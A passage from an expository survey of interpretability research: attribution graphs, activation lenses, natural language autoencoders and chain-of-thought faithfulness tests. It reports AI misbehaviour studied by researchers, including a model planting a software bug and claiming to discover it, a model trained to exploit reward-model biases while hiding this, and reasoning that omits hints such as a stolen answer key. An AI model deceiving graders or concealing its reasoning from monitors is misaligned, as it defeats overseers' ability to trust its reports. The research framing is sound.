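where a(s) is the strength of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of the paths between them. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a "Texas" feature of strength 4 has a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, a "say a capital" feature of strength 3 has a weight of 1, and an error term contributes −0.5. The input to "say Austin" is then 2 + 3 − 0.5 = 4.5, and each part of it has a known source.

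Features and effects become the nodes and edges of an *attribution graph*. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They put the absolute sizes of the direct effects in a matrix A, scaled so that the effects on each node add up to 1. A² then covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and the total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

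Dropping the least influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Because A ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, two effects that cancel out can both look important. Hundreds of nodes may still remain, and the researchers label these by hand and use their judgement to sort them into groups with similar roles. They need to group them because individual features are often too specific. For example, Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve.

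The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the real model. To test them, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the real model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. One layer after such a change, the two models still responded similarly, but the differences grew with each further layer.

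### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have worked out the state first or used a learned association between the two cities.

The graph contained both routes. On the longer one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, the word "capital" activated features for saying a capital, and the two together promoted "Austin". The shorter one linked "Dallas" directly to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt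 about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so the model must have used the intermediate step.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds numbers using separate paths for the approximate size of the answer and its exact last digit, unlike the method children learn at school. For 36 + 59, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On another path, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Together, these paths give 95. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, with only the last digit wrong.

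Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs features for particular pairs of digits. A feature's input is a sum, so the contributions of the two numbers, p and q, simply add up, and

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

A feature meant to detect a sum of 5 should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But if the feature only adds a contribution from each digit and becomes active above a threshold, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because those pairs use the same four contributions. The model therefore has to detect pairs of digits before it can detect their sum.

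The same digit-pair feature also appears in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year. The correct year is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark started from how language models represent numbers, and they describe addition as rotation on several circles, much as in the small network. More than one description may therefore fit the same behaviour.

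When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for that conversation contained the same rough and exact paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, while training shaped its method of adding without reference to those explanations.

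### Planning a rhyme

The researchers also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to write the line word by word and find a rhyme at the end.

Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". Adding a feature for "green" made the line end in "green", and the words leading up to it changed to fit. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. The same changes had no effect elsewhere in the line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because the transcoder missed some or because the model does not always plan.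 Researchers have since repeated the result on a newer model.

In another case, researchers trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models and not to reveal that it was doing so. A feature for those biases was active in all 100 short conversations the team tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format. Reward models supposedly gave higher scores to poems with an extra verse about the poem itself, for example. Suppressing the relevant features cut the probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. The feature was much easier to recognise, however, because the team already knew what the model had been trained to conceal.

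### Three quarters of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these show only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Sometimes the error terms hide everything of interest. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malicious software, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. In other cases the explanation lies in features that were *not* active. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are on by default, and familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model invents a fact about someone, researchers need to know what switched those features off, but a graph normally shows only active features. The researchers found this circuit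 by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up person, Michael Batkin.

The fixed attention patterns caused the most basic failure. Given a passage that mentioned Aunt Sally and ended at a second "Aunt", Haiku correctly continued with "Sally". The graph showed only that this "Sally" came from the earlier one, and left out the whole induction mechanism, which researchers had already explained in much smaller models.

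### Replications, and the tracing of attention

Anthropic fellows and Decode Research released free software for drawing attribution graphs in May 2025. The software works on models with public weights, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) mentions studies of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Researchers from five organisations later published joint replications and extensions, with a commentary by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

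Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a useful check on circuit tracing because other researchers had already worked out part of the mechanism. GPT-2 Small gives higher probability to years after 1711 when completing a sentence about a war that lasted from 1711 to 17-something. Michael Hanna and colleagues had traced this to neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's transcoder also found features that promote larger numbers, but some of them depended surprisingly little on the starting year. For example, one could promote "62" even if the war began in 1790. The method found relevant parts of the mechanism but broke the computation down differently.

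In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, began to fill in the missing attention. A head's score for a pair of positions depends on the vectors at both, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

score ≈ Σ a(i) b(j) (u(i)ᵀ W v(j))

Here u(i) and v(j) are the directions of features at the two positions, a(i) and b(j) are their strengths, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Biases and errors add further terms.

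In the Aunt Sally example, the largest terms showed that earlier heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle, and that heads at the second "Aunt" matched this mark. When the researchers removed this mark from the keys, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. This is the familiar induction circuit, except that it matches on meaning as well as on the exact word.

The team also studied how the model answers whether bananas are yellow. Some attention heads responded when the fruit and the colour matched, and others responded when they did not. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the input to these heads switched the model's answer from "yes" to "no". The team had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

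The method explains individual attention scores, but attention also depends on how the scores at different positions compete, and researchers still have to look for that by hand. The method also uses autoencoders in place of transcoders, so effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the team found "correct answer" features that steered attention to 1945, but error terms hid most of how the model had recognised the right date. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space that queries and keys share into a few readable components.

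### Models trained to be readable

All this work tries to untangle a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead trained small models at OpenAI to be less tangled from the start. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

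The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

One circuit with only 12 nodes and 9 connections determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. In an early layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and a second neuron's output is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key to find the opening mark, and the second as its value to copy the mark's type to the end of the quoted text.

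Another circuit determines whether a list in the code is inside another list, and so needs two closing brackets. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the model should make mistakes on long lists. The complete model did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Few circuit studies have predicted a failure on new inputs so directly, let alone one that also occurred in models of another kind.

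Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser makes its circuits easier to read but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. Changing the sparse model's internal representation of the type of quotation mark then changed the ordinary model's prediction, though the researchers call these results preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights can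 be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

### The largest model and the longest behaviour

Claude 3.5 Haiku is the largest model whose circuits any of these studies describes in detail. Anthropic has not published its size, but it was already the company's lightweight model in early 2025. Researchers may have traced larger models since. The longest behaviour traced in these studies is writing the second line of a couplet, and the account covers only the choice of the last word and some of its effects on the words before it. Each attribution graph explains a single token, so a 1,000-token answer would need 1,000 graphs, and researchers would still have to work out how the computation behind one token shaped the next.

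## How internal states are translated into words

Attribution graphs are slow to read because people have to label and group the features by hand. A quicker method is to convert an activation directly into words, using either the model's own output step or a second language model trained to describe activations. The words indicate what the model represents at one position in one layer, but not how the model computed it.

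### The logit lens

A model normally applies its unembedding matrix, W_U, only to the final vector. The logit lens applies it early, to the vector h(ℓ) at an intermediate layer ℓ:

softmax(W_U norm(h(ℓ)))

Here norm is a rescaling step that the model also applies before its final output. Sorting the probabilities ranks the words as if the model had stopped at layer ℓ.

In late layers the list often makes sense, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and little remains to be added. In earlier layers the list is mostly noise. The model may represent "spider" in those layers along one direction but use quite a different direction to output the word, and the logit lens detects only the output direction.

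The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, which researchers train to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output so well that it isn't useful for finding intermediate steps. On a prompt that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from about two-fifths of the way through the model and pushed "Mars" down the list.

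### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a lens based on cause and effect in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model.

Suppose someone makes a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at position t and at later positions. The Jacobian is a matrix of these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the j-th number of h(ℓ). The researchers computed Jacobians on 1,000 passages of text and averaged them over all passages and positions:

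J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

The lens multiplies an activation by this matrix before the usual output steps:

softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

If J(ℓ) were the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The averaging matters because the effects in a single passage reflect both a concept and how the model is using it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change moves an activation towards "France". It might raise the score of "Paris" by 2 in a question about capitals and "French" by 2 in a question about languages, while raising "France" by 1 in every question. Over four questions with four different answers, the average effect is 1 for "France" and 0.5 for each answer, so "France" ranks first. The lens therefore lists words that the model is disposed to say in some context, even if it is not about to say them in this one. Anthropic's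 *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which the list contained "ERROR" while the model was reading code with a bug that nobody had pointed out.

The Jacobian lens was worse than both older lenses at predicting the model's next token. But it was the best of the three at recovering known intermediate steps, and swapping its directions changed the model's answers more often than swapping theirs. Even a Jacobian lens averaged over only ten passages beat the others.

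### The J-space

Each token has its own direction at layer ℓ, given by its row of W_U J(ℓ). A vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so some combination of these directions can reproduce almost any activation. To pick out a smaller set, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at once. They define the J-space as all the vectors that have the form

Σ c(i) v(i), with every c(i) ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

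where v(i) is the direction for token i, and k is usually no more than 25. The nearest such vector to an activation is its J-space component, and whatever is left over is the remainder.

The J-space component accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in activations. Its contents are mostly meaningless in the first third of the model and become predictions of the next token in the last few layers. The experiments therefore focus on the layers between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through.

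### Testing whether it works like a workspace

According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain runs many specialised processes without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that many of those processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space has a similar role. If it does, a model should be able to report what the J-space contains, change those contents on request, reason with them and apply them to many tasks. It should also be able to do routine work without using those contents.

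To test how the model reports its internal states, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby". Some effect was to be expected, because the lens selects directions by their influence on the model's output.

The researchers therefore built concept vectors without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the model's activation just before it replied to a "Tell me about" prompt, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of a vector's variance. Yet swapping this component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in only 5 per cent, even though the researchers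 had scaled both changes to the same size.

To test deliberate control, researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As the model copied "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic", then "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers. The model output only the sentence. This is weaker evidence of control than it seems, because mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as an instruction to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, but telling it that the concept was irrelevant reduced how often it appeared.

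The tests of silent reasoning used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the lens partway through, though not in the prompt or the answer. To swap it for "ant", the researchers put the two directions in the columns of a matrix V and estimated how much of each the activation contained, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. They then exchanged the two amounts:

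h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ reverses the order of the two entries of c. If the activation contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", it now contains 0.2 and 3, and everything outside those two directions stays the same. The model answered "6".

Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the swap worked because the direction for "spider" already contains some "8".

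The researchers also built vectors for the unspoken concepts without using the lens, and repeated the comparison with the remainder. For the last column of the table, they held the relevant J-space contents at their original values so that later layers could not rebuild the concept there.

| What the swap changed | Lens directions | J-space component | Remainder | Remainder, with J-space contents held fixed |
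|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item the model names (new item in top five) | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| An unspoken step in reasoning (new answer ranked first) | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The second row is more surprising, because the definition of the lens does not require a model to reason with the directions that make it say words.

The evidence for flexible use is mixed. Replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, so several computations used the same representation. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling its strength raised that to 101. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or the lens directions do not match the directions the model uses for small numbers.

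The last test concerned routine work. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The information that kept it writing in Spanish must have been somewhere the swap did not reach, so the rest of the model's internal state also shapes its output.

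### What fails when researchers suppress the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues next removed the ten most active lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. When the removal covered the widest range of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text held intermediate results it would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

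The researchers describe the tasks that survived as automatic. That label explains less than it appears to, because they also propose defining "automatic" as independent of the J-space, and they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

The lens can reveal things the output leaves out. In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" as the model switched plans and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. But a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does, so a reading with no sign of misbehaviour would not prove that a model is harmless.

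### Training the answer to a question nobody asks

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when uninterrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by stopping Haiku 4.5 partway through about 10,000 tasks and adding a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote its answers with some of Anthropic's ethical principles in its context. The researchers then removed the principles from the examples and trained the model only on the answers.

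In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise its progress as an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had planted one. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another test, which included hidden instructions to mislead users, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also appeared more often in the lens.

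When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the first score rose back to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. Removing 63 directions raised the second score to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's, from 0.38 to 0.48.

The removal experiment is good evidence that much of the improvement depended on those directions, but weaker evidence for the theory that inspired the training. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also restored good behaviour in the misaligned GPT-4o, and that model was also learning from text by an honest writer. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind similarly objects that several theories of how language models work could have suggested the same training method.

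### Neuroscientists' comments and a replication

Nanda's remarks come from *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection that Anthropic invited. It opens with a commentary by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the neuronal version of workspace theory. They call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research" because it gives their theory a testable, mechanistic version. They are most interested that training produced the J-space without anyone designing it.

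The paper also lists differences between Claude and the human brain. Loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer passes information forward through its layers once for each token. About 25 lens directions are active at a time, compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory, although many of the 25 overlap in meaning. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of events.

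In a first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model inputs that blended the embeddings of two countries. In early layers, the activations changed in proportion to the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, they instead switched sharply from one country to the other. The two neuroscientists accept this as a step in the right direction, but say it is still unclear whether the model's limits resemble those of people.

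In their theory, information is conscious when it enters the workspace, so they see no barrier in principle to a conscious machine. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model has experiences. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and other researchers who study AI consciousness say the results should make people modestly more open to the possibility of it. They also doubt that the J-space is a global workspace in the full sense, since nobody has shown that the model contains separate modules for it to connect. For explaining how a model works, the analogy matters less than whether the lens finds representations that the model uses.

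Nanda is persuaded on that point. He and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model with public weights. Swapping words had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the model could hold a concept in mind on request with moderate success. The experiments on translation and spelling errors also replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, which Nanda says may be due to mistakes by his team or to Qwen being less capable. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the result could not show that Qwen used the intermediate step.

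Silent reasoning is the most interesting claim, but it held up worst in Qwen. For now, the strong evidence for it comes from Claude models, whose internals only Anthropic can examine. The replication also found that the lens often gave Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences. When Nanda's team steered against these tokens, the model misunderstood sentences more often. For example, it took the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a remark about nutrition.

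Gurnee and colleagues report several other limits. The lens can show only concepts that have a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Its output is a list without grammar, so it doesn't show how "spider", "legs" and "eight" are related. Some lists make no sense to anyone. The researchers also do not know how a concept gets into the J-space, or whether the early layers lack such contents or the lens fails to read them.

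### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe activations in full sentences, which avoids the restriction to single tokens. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but its intermediate code is English text.

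It consists of two networks, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which an activation h takes the place of one token's embedding, and it writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only z and produces a vector R(z). Training aims to minimise the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained. To calculate it, they divide the reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

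The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, with the description as input and h as the correct answer. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning. It samples descriptions and receives a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. A penalty limits how far it drifts from its starting point.

The verbaliser produced nonsense at first because the original model had never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore began by training both networks on summaries of text, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after being asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. This training brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

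The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. The two networks might also have developed a private code inside normal-looking English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

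### From a rabbit to a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit, which fits the earlier evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhyme in advance. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two vectors:

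Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

Adding a large enough multiple of Δ to the activation at the line break removed "rabbit" from the ending, and the most common replacements were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku with an autoencoder trained at a different layer.

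The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made the model more likely to say that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. A prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in the instructions rewarded even ones, and the model usually chose an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became more common, even though the edit did not say to produce them. But the model's original choice was fragile, and the experiment did not work on the public version of the model.

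### English questions, Russian answers

The most convincing case involves an unplanned fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the prompt mentioned vodka, but descriptions of earlier activations already referred to Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language long before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

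The researchers guessed that the model had learned from faulty examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to search English text for signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers looked in the training data and found examples like this. The descriptions had led them to this hypothesis, but they could check it without relying on the descriptions.

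### When the description is wrong

The descriptions also contain many invented details. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage did not mention, although the source did concern the right dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. Broad claims about a text's subject were more often correct than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions for several nearby positions.

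Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims in the descriptions stayed roughly level. Further training might have been expected to lower that rate, because deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. However, a false claim such as a wrong name from the right dynasty may still help the reconstructor find the right region of activation space.

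### One unexplained model describing another

The verbaliser is itself a language model, so nobody fully understands how it works either. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. The verbaliser might also draw its own conclusions from the activation and present them as the original model's. A lens is less able to add conclusions of its own because it multiplies every activation by the same matrix, but a person who sees "fake" and "injection" in its list of words still has to decide what they mean together.

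A verbaliser can be useful before anyone understands how it works if researchers can calibrate it against known cases, but they can do this only in part. They can check a claim about the input by reading the input. They have no such check for a claim that the model is planning a rhyme or deceiving a grader, and these are the claims that make the method worth having. The measured error rates apply to claims about the input, and nobody knows whether they hold for claims about planning or deception. The verbaliser's training adds to the doubt, because it first learned its task from another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking.

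Researchers can use the descriptions to get hypotheses quickly, without having to think of them themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by having AI agents investigate the model that had a hidden aim of exploiting reward models. Agents with the autoencoder could find the underlying cause without access to the training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. The choice of layer mattered, because autoencoders trained on a later layer picked up individual biases but not the general idea of exploiting a reward model. The researchers also use the descriptions to look for models that detect they are being tested.

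Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so the researchers find it impractical to describe every position in a text of more than roughly 10,000 tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method. For example, when Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator's wrong answer of 492 and reported 491, the descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph then showed that it relied more on its own earlier result than on the calculator's.

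### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle, a term introduced by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as which language the text is in. Researchers must train it on activations for which they already know the right answer, for instance because an earlier instruction in the conversation set the topic. A natural language autoencoder needs no such answers, so researchers can train it on any text, but users cannot ask it about a particular subject.

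Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles with some further training. These oracles did better than ones made directly from Opus 4.6, but giving the verbalisers more reinforcement learning beforehand did not consistently help. Another preparation, which trains a model to reproduce the text that came just before an activation, takes less compute and often worked about as well.

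Rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent. The oracles also gave confident but made-up answers, a problem that the narrow training data may have made worse. Such answers are harder to spot when the question supplies material for a plausible reply. An oracle asked whether the model represents the user as a Russian speaker could answer "yes" from the question alone, whereas the autoencoder had mentioned Russian without any question about it.

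## Whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

Most people who want to know how a model reached an answer read its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering. Unlike a verbaliser's description, this text is part of the input for everything the model writes next, so it can be part of the computation as well as a commentary on it.

### Why long reasoning may have to pass through text

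In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only when the model writes a token, which then enters at the first layer.

Suppose a task takes 200 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and a model with 60 layers can do one step per layer. The model can finish at most 60 steps before it writes something. To finish all 200, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back at least three times. Wider layers would not help, because the steps have to happen in order.

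*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) sets out this argument formally. The argument is the main reason to expect that people can oversee a model's hardest reasoning by reading it. But a model can do a good deal of reasoning in 60 layers without writing it down, as Claude did when it worked out "spider". The argument also shows only that information passes through the text, and the model might not use the words in their ordinary sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it usually does, because pretraining teaches models to use words as people do. Reinforcement learning weakens this reason, since it rewards whatever text leads to a right answer.

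### Faithful text and informative text

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was unfaithful in this sense, although the model gave it only after doing the sum.

Monitorability is a weaker property. A chain of thought is monitorable if a reader, usually another AI model, can tell from it what the model that wrote it did or is about to do. Suppose a model finds a leaked answer key, mentions it, and then writes a derivation that it did not need. The derivation is unfaithful, but a monitor would still catch the cheating. A chain of thought can also be faithful but not monitorable, if it matches the model's computation but is too terse for anyone to follow.

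Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe three kinds of monitorability test that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) developed. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt, and the monitor has to tell from the chain of thought whether they did. In a process test, the monitor has to identify which steps led to a correct answer. In an outcome test, it has to identify some property of the result, such as whether the code cheats. OpenAI scores monitors with g-mean², the share of positive cases caught multiplied by the share of negative cases cleared. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

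### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness is to put a hint in the prompt and see whether the model mentions it in its written reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from a stolen answer key. The five hints that added text to the prompt switched an answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. Young then had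 Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint:

faithfulness rate = cases that acknowledge the hint / cases in which the hint changed the answer

The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. Models acknowledged the stolen key in 79.4 per cent of cases but their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5 per cent.

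Young scored the same cases by a second method, which searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only the unclear ones to a panel of three AI judges.

| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
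| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Qwen3.5-27B came seventh by one method and first by the other. The methods disagreed most about the professor. Models acknowledged the professor in 53.9 per cent of cases according to Claude and 97.3 per cent according to the word search. A model might write that the professor favours C, work through the problem as if ignoring this, and choose C. The word search would count that as faithful, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion.

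DeepSeek-R1's 74.8 per cent is nearly twice the figure that Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. These percentages are therefore most useful for comparing models within one study. Even within one study, the count may include cases that do not belong, because any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer. If something other than the hint changed the answer, a chain of thought that omits the hint is accurate.

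By a rough word count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. For gpt-oss-120b the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to pick an option, so a short answer would have left out most of the working anyway. Either way, someone who sees only the answer learns much less about what influenced it.

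### Cutting and corrupting the working

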